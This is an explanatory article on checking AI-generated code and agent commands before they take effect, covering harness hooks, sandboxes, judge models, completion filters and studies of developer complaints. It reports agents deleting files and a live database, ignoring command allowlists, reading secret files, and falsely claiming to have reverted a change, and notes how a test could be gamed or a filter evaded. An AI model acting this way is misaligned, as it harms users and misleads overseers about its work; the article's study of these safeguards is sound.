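# Automated verification of AI-generated code and commands before they reach developers

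## How model output becomes code and commands on a developer's machine

In automated verification of AI-generated code, software tests a language model's proposal before it appears on a developer's screen, changes a file or runs as a command. Programmers have tested code automatically for decades, but mostly after a person had written and reviewed it. Tools built on language models can produce code faster than their users can read it. In *Impossible to hide secret*, a study of developers' complaints about such tools, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) asked vendors to verify model output before recommending it. Where such a check could run, and what information it could use, depends on how the tools work.

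An integrated development environment (IDE) is the program in which a developer writes, runs and debugs code. It combines a text editor with access to the compiler, the test runner and the project's version history. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text and code, whose only function is to generate more text from a given text (the prompt). Models "don't execute code or access files directly", according to *Understand language models*, part of the manual for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.

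In a coding agent, a surrounding program called the harness gives the model tools for reading files, editing files, and running commands. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, which is text that names the tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model generates its next response from the updated prompt. This loop continues until the model answers without calling a tool or the harness stops it.

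Akhond and colleagues use the term LLM-native IDE only for tools designed from the start around a large language model, not for ordinary IDEs with a plugin added. Their examples are Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. These don't all fit the definition neatly, since Copilot runs in VS Code as an extension and Claude Code is mainly a terminal program, but all four produce the same kinds of output.

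### Completions, edits and commands

A completion is a proposed continuation of the code the developer is typing. VS Code shows it as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor, and the developer presses Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it. The editor can also propose a change elsewhere in the file, such as in code that uses a function the developer has just altered. Neither kind of suggestion changes the project until the developer accepts it.

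Agents produce file edits and shell commands, which the harness can apply or run itself. A shell command is a line of text that the operating system executes, usually with all of the user's permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the scope as anything the user could run from the command line, including build tools, version control, package managers, and scripts.

Suppose a Python project has a function, `parse_deadline`, that turns text into a date but accepts only the format `2026-03-05`. Someone adds a test that calls it with "5 March 2026", the test fails, and the developer types "fix this failing test". Anthropic uses nearly the same request as an example and lists the likely steps: run the tests, read the error, find the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

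The model's first output is a call to the shell tool with the text `pytest`, the name of a common test runner. The harness runs it and returns the error message. After reading the function, the model generates an edit that replaces the date-reading line with a call to `dateutil`, a library that accepts dates in many formats. The harness saves the edit and reruns the tests, which fail with a new error because `dateutil` isn't installed on this machine.

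The model therefore outputs `pip install python-dateutil` next. Pip is Python's package installer, and by default it downloads from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can publish. The package is called `python-dateutil` in the registry but `dateutil` in the code, so the model has to supply the registry name, and a wrong guess could download a stranger's package. The installation succeeds, the tests pass on the third run, and the agent reports that it has finished.

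These steps carry quite different risks. The edit changed a few lines in a file that the developer can restore. The installation brought in code from outside the project and may have run some of it, since packages can include installation scripts. Even `pytest` carries some risk because it executes whatever the tests import, and by the third run that included both the new edit and the new package.

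### Four moments at which a check can act

A model only generates text, so its output has no effect until another program acts on it. Vendors and developers can put a gate between the output and its effect. A gate is a point in the software where the result of a check decides whether an action goes ahead, stops, or is escalated to a person or a slower check. There are four natural places for a gate.

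Completions should be checked before they are displayed, which is also when a check has the least time and information. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes the path from keystroke to ghost text. The extension first looks for something to reuse, such as a cached suggestion or a request still streaming from the previous keystroke. If it finds nothing, it gathers context from the current file, the open files and the workspace, sends a prompt, adjusts the answer for style, indentation and syntax, and decides whether to show one line or several. A check would fit beside that adjustment step. Microsoft publishes no time limit for the step, but the default delay before display is zero milliseconds, and a suggestion is little use to someone who has typed past it. A reasonable guess is that a check has a fraction of a second to run. It also has little information to work with, because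 the file is half-written and may not compile whatever the model adds, and the only evidence of what the developer intends is in the surrounding names and comments.

A check has more time before an edit is applied, because the developer has handed over a task and is waiting for it. It can compare the complete old and new versions of the file and look at the rest of the project. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a hook, which is a script or other handler that the harness runs at a fixed point. A hook on the `PreToolUse` event can block a tool call before it executes. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists default time limits of 600 seconds for a script, 30 seconds for a question to a model and 60 seconds for a second agent that can read files. These are maximums, and few people would accept a ten-minute wait for each edit.

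The review screen, with deleted lines in red and new ones in green, often appears after the harness has saved the edits. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that pending edits are already on disk, so running the program or its tests uses them, and that the Keep button only clears the "pending" mark. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the same arrangement and warns that if a program reloads itself on every change, an agent's code might execute before anyone has reviewed it. Both editors can hold back edits to sensitive or configuration files until a person approves them. The new `parse_deadline` would not fall under such a rule, so any run of the program would use it as soon as the harness saved it.

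Before a command runs, the check has the command's exact text and the directory in which it would run, but not its effect. For example, the word `pytest` doesn't show what the tests do. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes how the company's recommended mode handles this problem. Commands on an allowlist run immediately, and others run inside a sandbox if they can work within its limits. The rest go to a judge model, which is a language model that approves or refuses another model's output. This judge can open files on the developer's machine, for instance to read a script that the command would start. If it refuses the command, the agent can try another approach or ask the developer.

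By default, Cursor's sandbox can reach the common package registries, including PyPI. The installation in the example could therefore succeed without anyone approving the package, if it wrote only inside the project folder. A mistaken command is also harder to undo than a bad edit, because the checkpoints in VS Code and Claude Code restore files but do not reverse a finished command's effects on a remote system.

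The last moment to check a change is before merge, when it is about to join the version of the code that the whole team shares. Developers usually propose the change as a pull request, and GitHub's *Managing protected branches* describes rules that block a pull request until automated checks pass or a set number of reviewers approve. No developer is waiting to type the next line, so a check can take minutes or hours, run the entire test suite on a clean machine and examine the change as a whole. In the example, a clean machine would catch a fault that no earlier test run could. The agent installed `python-dateutil` on the developer's computer but never added it to the project's list of dependencies, so the tests pass there but fail on any machine without the package. A check at this stage is too late to prevent the installation, because pip has already run.

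Some safeguards take effect before the model generates a tool call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with five layers of protection. Three of them (approval rules, validation inside each tool, and hooks) act on a tool call after the model has generated it. Another is wording in the prompt. The last withholds tools from the model. OpenDev's planning agent is given no tool for writing files, so there are no file writes to check.

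### Four questions about one piece of output

Is the output well formed? Code is well formed if it follows the language's grammar and refers to functions and libraries that exist. A command is well formed if its program and options exist and the files it names are at the paths given. The edit in the example was valid Python but failed on its first run because `dateutil` was not installed. Of the four questions, this one usually takes the least work to answer, because the output only has to be compared with a grammar or a list of what is on the machine.

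Code that runs correctly can still be insecure. For example, it may insert untrusted input directly into a database query. Similarly, a package that installs without errors may contain a known vulnerability or a malicious script. A security check needs a catalogue of weaknesses to compare against, and it will be poor at detecting any that the catalogue omits.

Deciding whether code does what was asked requires a specification, a statement of what the code should do that is precise enough to check the code against. "Fix this failing test" is an imprecise specification. An agent could satisfy it by deleting the test, or by making `parse_deadline` return 5 March 2026 for every input. An honest fix can also be wrong. By default, `dateutil` reads 05/03/2026 as 3 May, so a European user's deadline moves by two months while every test passes. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*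 lists incorrect output and misunderstood intent as separate hazards, and adds that an agent's own report of completion does not prove that the work meets the requirements.

A verifier can also check whether the agent is permitted to take an action, regardless of the action's quality. For example, a team may require discussion before anyone adds a dependency, so installing a package without that discussion is wrong even if the package is sound. The verifier checks the action against a policy that someone has to write down, as a list of allowed commands, a set of files that are off limits, or a sentence in plain English.

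A "yes" to one of these questions is little evidence of a "yes" to the others. A claim that a tool "verifies" its output is uninformative unless the reader knows which question its makers meant.

### Reading, running and confining code

Static analysis examines code or a command without running it. A typical analyser parses the text into a tree, then searches the tree for suspect patterns or traces where data can flow. Static analysis can cover paths that no test exercises, but it has to approximate what the program would do, so it flags some harmless code.

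Running the code, usually against tests, shows what it does with the inputs tried but gives no assurance about other inputs. If the code is harmful, running it also causes the harm.

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. It makes running unknown code less dangerous and can enforce part of a permission policy, but it does not check whether the code is correct. Its coverage is also limited. In VS Code, the sandbox restricts a command and its child processes, such as package managers and build scripts, but not the agent's own file-editing tools, which go through separate permission checks.

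### Counting a check's mistakes

Anthropic's manual includes a sample hook that refuses any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. In the walkthrough, the hook blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`. If that folder holds only leftovers from a build, this is a false alarm, because the check has flagged an acceptable action. The hook would allow the same deletion written as `rm -r -f`, because that command doesn't contain the forbidden string, and this would be a miss if the folder mattered.

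Comparing checks requires counting such cases. The invented figures below describe a check that examined 1,000 commands, 50 of which were harmful.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Let through | 10 (misses) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful commands that the check flagged (40 of 50, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable commands that it flagged (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged commands that were harmful (40 of 135, or about 30%). Accuracy, the share of all commands that the check sorted correctly, is 89.5%, but it is close to useless here because a check that never flagged anything would score 95%.

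Precision depends on how common harm is as well as on the check. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the harmful share of all commands, then

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 5%, this gives the 30% above. The same check has 89% precision on a test set in which half the commands are harmful. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate a tool's precision in everyday use, where most of an agent's actions are presumably harmless.

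The low figure matters when a person has to review the flagged commands. If the gate escalates all 135, the developer reads 95 harmless commands to find the 40 harmful ones, and VS Code's manual warns that people who approve command after command pay less attention to what they are approving. Some of the 40 will then run with the developer's approval.

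## The study of developer complaints that led to the proposal

The proposal to verify model output automatically came from a study of developer complaints. Akhond and colleagues, at York University and the University of Calgary in Canada, collected Reddit posts in which developers described security and privacy problems with LLM-native IDEs. They sorted the problems into categories and based their recommendations to vendors on the results. They did not build or test a verification tool.

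### How the researchers found the complaints

The researchers downloaded 15.4 million posts and comments, dating from January 2023 to March 2026, from 46 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Some of these subreddits were devoted to a single tool, such as r/cursor, and others to programming in general. There were far too many posts and comments to read, so a language model, GPT-OSS:20B, sorted them first. The researchers wrote its instructions with the help of 20 example posts. They tuned the instructions to keep anything that might be relevant, because people would read whatever the model kept but would never see most of what it discarded.

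The model kept 3,801 posts. Two researchers independently read all of them and disagreed on only 26, which the whole team then discussed. This left 446 relevant posts, so the model's precision was about 12%.

The researchers also read 300 of the posts the model had discarded, to check for missed complaints, and found none that were relevant. This is reassuring, but 300 is a small sample. The subreddits that supplied the 446 posts contained 1.1 million posts in total. If one in a thousand discarded posts were relevant, a sample of 300 would usually contain none of them, yet the study would have missed about 1,100 complaints, more than twice as many as it kept. The study's list of problems is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how common each one is.

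The researchers then labelled each post by what the tool had reportedly done and merged similar labels into categories. They counted 297 posts about security and 194 about privacy, with 45 posts counted in both groups. The 446 posts had 6,280 comments, which the researchers searched for advice.

### Five kinds of security complaint

The percentages below are shares of the 297 security posts, and the post counts are calculated from them. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some posts belong to two categories.

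| Category | Share | Posts | A reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized file operations | 43.1% | 128 | Cline, a coding agent, silently deleted files it was modifying when requests to the model got stuck |
| Operational safety | 23.9% | 71 | Replit's agent deleted a live customer database |
| Unsafe generated code | 18.2% | 54 | Cursor generated website code that contained search-engine spam |
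| Violated user constraints | 16.5% | 49 | Cursor ran `git commit`, which records changes in the project's history, although the command was not on the user's allowlist |
| Third-party tools | 4.7% | 14 | An external tool server connected to Cursor sent malicious data disguised as tool calls |

Deletion is by far the most common complaint, accounting for 28.3% of the security posts, or about 84. One user in the same category had asked for an analysis with no code changes, and complained that the tool started editing anyway about half the time.

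The operational safety count includes posts that don't report an incident. About 46 of the 71 posts are labeled "general security concerns", a label the researchers also used for worries and questions. One such post asks whether there is any standard for protecting Claude Code from manipulation. Only 11 posts report that a tool destroyed something in production, meaning the systems that serve real users.

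The boundaries between categories are a matter of judgement. One developer had told Cursor never to push code to GitHub (upload it there), but it occasionally did so anyway. The researchers give this as an example of an operational safety problem, but it would fit equally well under violated constraints.

Among the 194 privacy posts, the largest group (45.9%) concerns unclear data practices, such as whether a vendor trains models on a customer's code. Another 14.4% report that a tool read passwords, access keys or other secrets without the user intending it to.

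### What other developers advised

A model extracted suggestions from the comments and two researchers corrected its labels by hand, which left 1,318 comments with usable advice. The most common suggestion, in 345 comments, was to change the tool's settings to limit what the agent could do. One commenter recommended running Claude under a separate user account with no access to sensitive files.

Manual review of generated code (239 comments) and version control (232) came next. Version control keeps earlier copies of a project, so a developer can restore what an agent has damaged. It doesn't prevent the damage, and it can't restore a database or files that the developer never saved to the project's history. When one user lost about 30,000 lines of code, a commenter replied that so much work should have been backed up.

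Sandboxing appeared in 105 comments. In a thread about an agent that had tried to delete a user's home folder, one developer advised always running agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Other comments recommended protecting files that hold secrets (143) or running a model locally so that no code leaves the machine (94).

Akhond and colleagues treat this advice as evidence that developers rely on safeguards outside the tools, but a person who recommends a virtual machine to a stranger may not use one. None of the researchers' categories is for automated tests or security scanners. The commenters wanted to restrict the agent, review its work themselves, or be able to undo it, so the idea of a built-in automatic check seems to have come mainly from the researchers.

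### What the researchers ask vendors to build

The paper makes the proposal twice. Its recommendations include a "native verification layer to validate generated code against security and privacy standards before integration". Its closing message to designers is broader: "LLM outputs should undergo extensive automated verification before being recommended to developers."

These are different requests. The first covers only code, and "before integration" could mean before the harness saves an edit or before a team merges it. The second covers everything a model produces, which would include shell commands, and puts the check before the developer sees the output. That timing suits completions but suits agents less well, because an agent often runs a command without recommending it to anyone first.

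The recommendations attribute 17.8% of security problems to unsafe code, but the results section gives 18.2%. The difference is one post (53 of 297 instead of 54) and doesn't affect the argument for the proposal.

The paper does not include a design for the verification layer or specify whether the layer would read the code, run it, or ask a second model about it. It also does not name the "security and privacy standards" the layer would check against. The researchers classified the complaints using international standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages information security and does not list faults that a program could look for in a function. The paper does not evaluate the layer either, so readers cannot tell how many of the 446 complaints it might have prevented, how many false alarms it would raise, or how long developers would wait for it.

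### Who is responsible for what

The paper recommends overlapping duties for vendors and developers. Vendors should verify output automatically, enforce the access limits that users set, ship strict default settings, and make the agent's plans and execution logs easy to inspect. They should also vet agents and extensions centrally, much as Apple and Google vet phone apps. Developers should verify suggested changes before approving them and keep up ordinary practices such as code review.

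Both sides are therefore supposed to check the same code, and the paper does not make clear who is responsible for a flaw that both miss. It says in one sentence that the verification layer would ensure "developer liability", but does not explain whether this means protecting developers from blame or holding them responsible.

Responsibility can be divided more clearly by what each side is able to do. A developer can write a list of allowed commands, but only the vendor can make the harness obey it. If Cursor runs a command that isn't on the list, the developer has already done their part. The vendor can't know whether a customer writes dates with the day or the month first, so someone who knows the code's purpose has to check that the code fulfills it. Backups are also mostly the developer's job, at least for files on their own machine.

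Developers also don't always get the chance to review changes. Akhond and colleagues point out that features that apply edits automatically often bypass manual review. Developers who do review changes may be relying on a false account of what the agent did. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe a user who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying the existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the change, but it had not. In 86 of the 547 failures they collected (15.7%), the agent claimed to have done something when there was no evidence that it had. Developers can hardly carry their share of the responsibility unless the vendor gives them a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the model's own summary.

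### Would checking the code answer the complaints?

If "verification" means scanning generated code for security flaws, it would not address most of the security complaints. At most 54 of the 297 security posts concern unsafe code. About 29 report vulnerable or malicious code and about 4 report untrusted packages, so a code scanner is an obvious remedy for roughly 33 posts, or 11% of the security complaints. About 23 others concern behaviour that the researchers attribute to hallucination, where the model proceeds from false assumptions about the project or the task. In their example, a user found that after ten or so rounds of conversation, Cursor began changing code outside the requirements. Those changes might contain no security flaw.

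The proposal would do better if "LLM outputs" included edits and commands. A check could then refuse a deletion outside the task or a commit that the user has forbidden. This would test whether the user had permitted the action, though, rather than whether the code was correct. The user who asked only for analysis would have been right to object even if the edit had been perfect.

The researchers trace seven of their ten security and privacy categories to the design of the surrounding system, two to the language model, and one to both. In the typical case of unauthorized file access, the tool carried out what the model generated without enforcing the developer's restrictions. Fixing this means enforcing those restrictions, which may not require judging the model's output beyond identifying which file it names. Many of the privacy complaints were about vague data policies, which checking output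 would not clarify.

A separate collection of complaints shows a similar pattern. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers accepted 547 as genuine safety failures. Agents had ignored an explicit instruction in 40.4% of the 547, carried out a destructive operation in 24.5%, and bypassed an access control in 18.3%. Only 41 issues (7.5%) involved insecure code, and one involved an invented package.

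Both collections depend on voluntary reports, so they probably undercount flaws in code. A developer notices a missing folder within minutes, but a database query that lets an attacker in can go unnoticed for years in a working program. The reports are therefore weak evidence that insecure code is a minor problem. They do show that a vendor who added only a code scanner would leave most of these developers with the problem they complained about.

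### Complaints are not failure rates

Of the 297 posts, 128 (43.1%) described a problem with file operations. This percentage does not show how often agents mishandle files, or whether file errors are more frequent than insecure code. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of everything the agents did, including their successes, which Reddit posts do not provide. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that their counts reflect patterns of discussion. Comparisons between products require the same caution. Cursor appears in 130 of the posts, more than any other tool, but it is also among the tools that Reddit users discuss most.

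Another study, which shares two authors with theirs, gives some idea of how common these complaints are. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026), in *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, classified 14,714 posts on Cursor's official forum from August 2023 to November 2025. Only 305 (2.1%) were mainly about privacy or security, and 120 of those (0.8% of the total) were about sandboxes, command permissions and preventing destructive commands. Users wrote far more about features, usability and price. They put each post in only one category, so some complaints about destructive agents may be among the 395 posts on agent reliability.

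Measuring how often agents make a mistake requires giving them set tasks and inspecting the results. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark built from 115 real projects, comparing each project's files before and after the agent's work. The open-source agent smolagents, running on GPT-5, deleted files it had not been asked to delete in 24% of file-management tasks and in none of the code-writing tasks. For OpenHands, another open-source agent, the figures with the same model were 16.5% and zero. The file-management tasks involved moving and deleting things, so they offered more opportunities for this mistake. A single rate for unwanted deletions would therefore mean little without a description of the tasks. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

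Most of the Reddit reports are also unconfirmed. The researchers file one post under changes to the operating system because the user's desktop icons began shifting while a project was open in Cursor. The quoted text doesn't show that Cursor was the cause. In another case, VirusTotal, a website that combines the results of many antivirus products, reported nine detections in a program that Cursor had written. Antivirus products sometimes flag harmless new software, so the detections don't establish that the program was malicious.

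A few reports have firmer support. One user complained that GitHub Copilot read a `.env` file, where projects commonly keep passwords and access keys, despite settings that should have prevented it. When the researchers tried to reproduce this, Copilot read the file and attempted to modify it after two rounds of debugging a database connection. A gate on the agent's tool calls could have stopped this.

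*Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a paper on editors that predict a developer's next change, describes a leak that verifying the model's output would not have prevented. A developer looked at a secret key in a configuration file, and the key later turned up in plain text in the code. This happened even when the developer had put the file on Cursor's exclusion list. Cursor's makers confirmed that the leak occurred because the editor included recently viewed code in the context it gave the model. A check on the suggestion could have kept the key out of the code, but the editor had already sent the key to the model by then.

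## Checking completions inside the editor before they are shown

An IDE keeps an index of a project's functions, classes and variables, with their types and where they are defined. It uses this index to underline mistakes and to list an object's methods in a menu. It can also use the index to detect when a completion refers to something that does not exist. JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, runs this check in Full Line Code Completion, a feature that suggests the rest of the line a developer is typing.

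### How JetBrains filters a suggestion

*Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes the Python version. A small model, slightly over 100 MB, runs on the developer's own machine. It takes the file's path and the code above the cursor as input and generates several candidate lines, each with a score that reflects its probability as a continuation.

The editor then passes the candidates through filters. One removes dangerous text such as `rm -rf` or `DROP DATABASE`, along with secrets and profanity. Another removes low-scoring candidates. The slowest filter runs last and applies the editor's code inspections, which check for names that don't exist, mismatched types and calls with the wrong number of arguments.

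Suppose a project has a class `Task` with two attributes, `title` and `deadline`, and a developer is writing a function that takes a `Task` called `task`. The developer types `if task.` and the model generates two candidates, `if task.due_date < today:` and `if task.deadline < today:`. The first scores higher, perhaps because `due_date` is a common name in the public code used for training. The inspection of that candidate would go roughly like this:

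1. The editor parses the line as if it were already in the file.
2. It finds the definition of `task`, which gives the type as `Task`.
3. It looks up `Task` in the index and searches the class's attributes for `due_date`.
4. It finds no match, so it discards the candidate.

The second candidate passes because `deadline` is in the index and holds a date, which Python can compare with `today`. If several candidates pass, the editor picks the one with the highest score, closes any open brackets or quotes, and shows the line as ghost text.

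The inspections have a time limit, and the editor hides any suggestion whose correctness is still undecided when it expires. This is a sensible default for completions, since without a suggestion the developer only has to do some more typing.

The filter has to distinguish a name that only lacks its import from one that does not exist, because the editor can add a missing import itself. Developers often use a library before adding its import line, so JetBrains removed half of the import statements from its training files to teach the model to suggest names from libraries that the file has not yet imported.

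According to JetBrains' manual page *Full Line code completion*, each language has its own set of checks, and most languages have a check for names that don't exist. The manual describes this as a guarantee that the editor won't suggest non-existent variables and methods. That is a strong claim for Python, because a program can add attributes to an object while it runs and a function doesn't have to declare the types it accepts, so the editor sometimes can't tell whether a name exists.

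### What filtering did to acceptance and errors

Semenkin and colleagues report that the correctness filter wrongly removes only 1% of valuable suggestions. They give no detection rate, so their figures don't show how many faulty lines developers still see.

JetBrains also compared users who had the feature with users who had only the older completion menu. Among Python users, completions of any kind produced 22% of code with the feature and 17% without it. For Kotlin, the shares were 30% and 28%. Python users accepted about 38% of the full-line suggestions they saw, and people with the feature did not undo or delete completions significantly more often. These results cover the whole feature, including the model, so they can't show how much the filter contributed. The participants had volunteered to try early releases and may not be typical.

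Google had built a similar filter earlier, and its figures come closer to isolating the filter's effect. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes a completion tool that more than 10,000 Google developers used. A separate program checked that the names in each suggestion existed, calls had the right number of arguments, and values had the expected types. In Go, about 8% of suggestions contained compilation errors, and the check removed 80% of those. Assuming it removed nothing else, about 1.7% of the suggestions that developers saw would still have failed to compile.

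Over the first six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9 in languages with the check and 1.3 in languages without it. If the languages were otherwise alike, the check's own effect would be a factor of about 1.5, but Google did not assign the check to languages at random. Removing bad suggestions can directly explain little of the increase. If the filter removed 6.4% of suggestions (80% of 8%) and developers would have accepted none of them, the acceptance rate would rise by a factor of only 1.07. Tabachnyk and Nikolov think developers came to trust the suggestions more, which is plausible.

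JetBrains still sells its feature. The IntelliJ IDEA 2026.2 manual describes it as a local model that comes with the Ultimate subscription and covers Java, Kotlin, JavaScript, TypeScript and CSS. JetBrains ships the Java and Kotlin models with the program and offers some others as downloads. Users can now choose to get suggestions of several lines, which give the inspections more names to resolve and more chances to find a fault. JetBrains has also moved its cloud-based completion, which runs on larger models, to the same process inside the editor, starting with version 2024.2 of its AI Assistant (JetBrains, 2024).

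### Why there is time for names and types but not for tests

JetBrains measured an average of 150 milliseconds between the start of a completion and its appearance on screen. Google allowed less than 100 milliseconds for the whole process. Its model typically took about 40, which left roughly 60 for the check and everything else.

A check of names and types can fit into that time because the editor parsed the project's files and built its index before the developer began the line, so only the new text needs analysis. Google's tool likewise kept parsed copies of the code in memory.

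A build has to compile the program, and a test run also has to start it, which can take seconds or minutes. Even a five-second build would take more than 30 times as long as JetBrains' average completion, and it would often fail because the file is half-written. Running the code would be worse, because the editor generates new suggestions continually as the developer types and would execute unaccepted code many times an hour.

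### Blocking wrong tokens during generation

A filter can only keep or discard a finished line, whereas type-constrained decoding checks the code while the model is generating it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a system for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types.

Models generate text in tokens, pieces of text often only a few characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Mündler and colleagues added a check after the draw. The software keeps the token if the program so far, including that token, could still be completed as a well-typed program. Otherwise, it sets that token's probability to zero and draws again without rerunning the model.

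More formally, let *L* be the set of well-typed programs. The software accepts a partial program *s* only if it belongs to

*L*ᵖ = { *s* : there is some text *s′* such that *s* followed by *s′* is in *L* }.

An ordinary type checker can't make this decision because it tests whether a program is in *L*, so it rejects anything unfinished. The researchers wrote a new parser that tracks each variable's type and searches for a way to complete the current expression.

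In one example, the program has already defined `num` as a number, and the code so far ends with `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires text as its first input. The table shows five possible continuations.

| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | No variable called `number` exists |
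| `()` | accept | reject | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accept | reject | `num` is a number, not text |
| `.toString()` | accept | accept | This turns the number into text |

Without the constraint, the model CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With it, the parser searched for a way to get text from a number. It found that calling a number's `toString` method returns text, so it allowed `.toString()`, which the model then generated.

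The researchers tested six openly available models on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. When models wrote functions from a description, the constraint cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect grammar check would have cut them by only 9% and 5%, because most of the errors involved types. The share of functions that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average, in relative terms.

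Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, with a median time of about 5 to 12 seconds per function. The extra time comes from running the check rather than redrawing tokens. With one of the smaller models, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

The parser covers only part of TypeScript. To estimate what a complete version would achieve, the researchers kept every program that compiled without help and applied the constraint only to the others. Some errors remained because the models didn't always recover when the constraint blocked their first choice. In one case, it stopped CodeLlama from calling a `sort` method that numbers don't have. The model generated `toString` instead, then kept adding text operations and never finished the function.

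The method also needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which vendors of commercial models generally don't provide. A vendor could build the constraint into its own service, as some have done to make models produce valid JSON.

A constraint based on incomplete information can also make code worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) generated rules from the documentation of Python libraries and used them to restrict which tokens a model could produce. On a set of data-science tasks, the share of correct answers from Qwen3 8B fell from 34.2% to 29.9%, while the share with invented library features barely changed. The researchers attribute such losses partly to gaps in the documentation.

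### Letting an agent repair the errors

An editor can drop a faulty completion, but if a harness dropped an agent's faulty edit, the task would remain unfinished. In Kiro, Amazon's editor built around a coding agent, the agent reads the editor's error messages after an edit and tries to fix the errors. The messages come from language servers, background programs that analyse code while a developer works and supply the editor's red underlines.

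One of Kiro's examples is an agent that writes `user.getName()` in a project where `user` has a `name` property but no `getName` method. The language server looks up the type of `user`, finds no such method, and produces an error with a line number and a description. The harness adds the error to the prompt. The model replaces the call with `user.name`, and a second check finds no errors. Each check takes under 35 milliseconds, according to Kiro, but generating the repair takes longer.

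The second check shows only that `user.name` exists. If `user` also had a `username` property that held a login name, the model could have chosen that instead, and the check would still have passed. The model could also have declared `user` as `any`, a TypeScript type that switches off most checking, which would have removed the error without fixing the code.

Kiro's makers compared several days of use before and after they introduced the feature and found that agents ran 29% fewer commands afterward, which they attribute to fewer builds and test runs. Other differences between those days could also explain the drop, and skipping a test run helps only if the run would have found nothing that the language server missed. The company also claims that code quality improved but gives no figure.

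Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested a similar kind of repair with a different model. They gave o3-mini faulty answers together with error reports from Pyright, a Python type checker. On the data-science tasks, this raised the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without an error from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. When o3-mini worked without an analyser's report, it did slightly better on both measures (85.3% and 49.3%). These are older models, and the experiment did not use an editor's index of an existing project, so Kiro's agent may get more from its error messages.

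False alarms matter more when an agent acts on the warnings than in a completion filter, because the agent may spend time changing correct code. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark that uses many different libraries, only 32% of the Claude 3 answers that Pyright flagged contained an actual error.

### Well-typed code can still be wrong

In *Stop Sending IDE-Catchable AI Code Errors to Review*, JetBrains (2026) claims that static analysis can detect around 20–25% of "AI code hallucinations". It links to *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read code from six models and sorted the errors by type. Two of their categories fall within that range. Misused library functions make up 20.41% of the errors, and conflicts with the rest of the project make up 24.56%. If JetBrains took its range from these figures, it is not a detection rate, because both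 categories include errors that a type checker would not normally notice, such as failing to check whether a file exists in the first and wrong network addresses in the second.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two type checkers and a set of library rules on code from six models. The tools found between 14% and 85% of the invented library features, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers then examined 600 cases by hand to estimate how many a static check could ever catch, and their estimates ranged from 48.5% to 77% across the three benchmarks. Other cases depended on facts outside the code, such as the contents of a data file or a detail missing from the request.

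Some of the successful detections were accidental. In the data-science sample, the type checkers flagged 56.7% of the cases but identified the real fault in only 37.6%. An accidental detection can still help a completion filter, which hides the line either way, but an agent that reads the same message may repair the wrong thing.

Most wrong programs in the type-constrained experiments had no type errors. Without the constraint, Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model on MBPP, failed about 91 of the 384 tasks, but only 19 of those programs failed to compile. The other 72 or so compiled and then failed their tests, so even a perfect type check would not have caught them.

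Zhang and colleagues give an example of this kind of fault, in which a model was asked for code that handled local time in a particular time zone and left the time zone out. A missing step like that leaves no unknown name for an editor to flag, so finding it requires a specification, such as a test.

Insecure code can pass for the same reason. In another of their examples, a model used `yaml.load` to read a settings file where the project's own developers had used `yaml.safe_load`. Both functions exist, and in older versions of the library both accept the same input, but `load` can execute code hidden in the file. An editor that checks only names and types would show either suggestion. To reject `yaml.load`, it needs a security rule that identifies the function as unsafe.

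## Scanning generated code and its packages for security flaws

A program that calls `yaml.load` can work as expected on ordinary files and still be open to attack through a malicious one. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents leave flaws of this kind in working code in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities from existing software and made three tasks from each, 450 in total, by removing the function that contained the vulnerability, the whole file, or a large part of the project. They then asked six agents to rewrite the missing code from a description that said what it should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new program worked and whether a known attack on the original succeeded against it.

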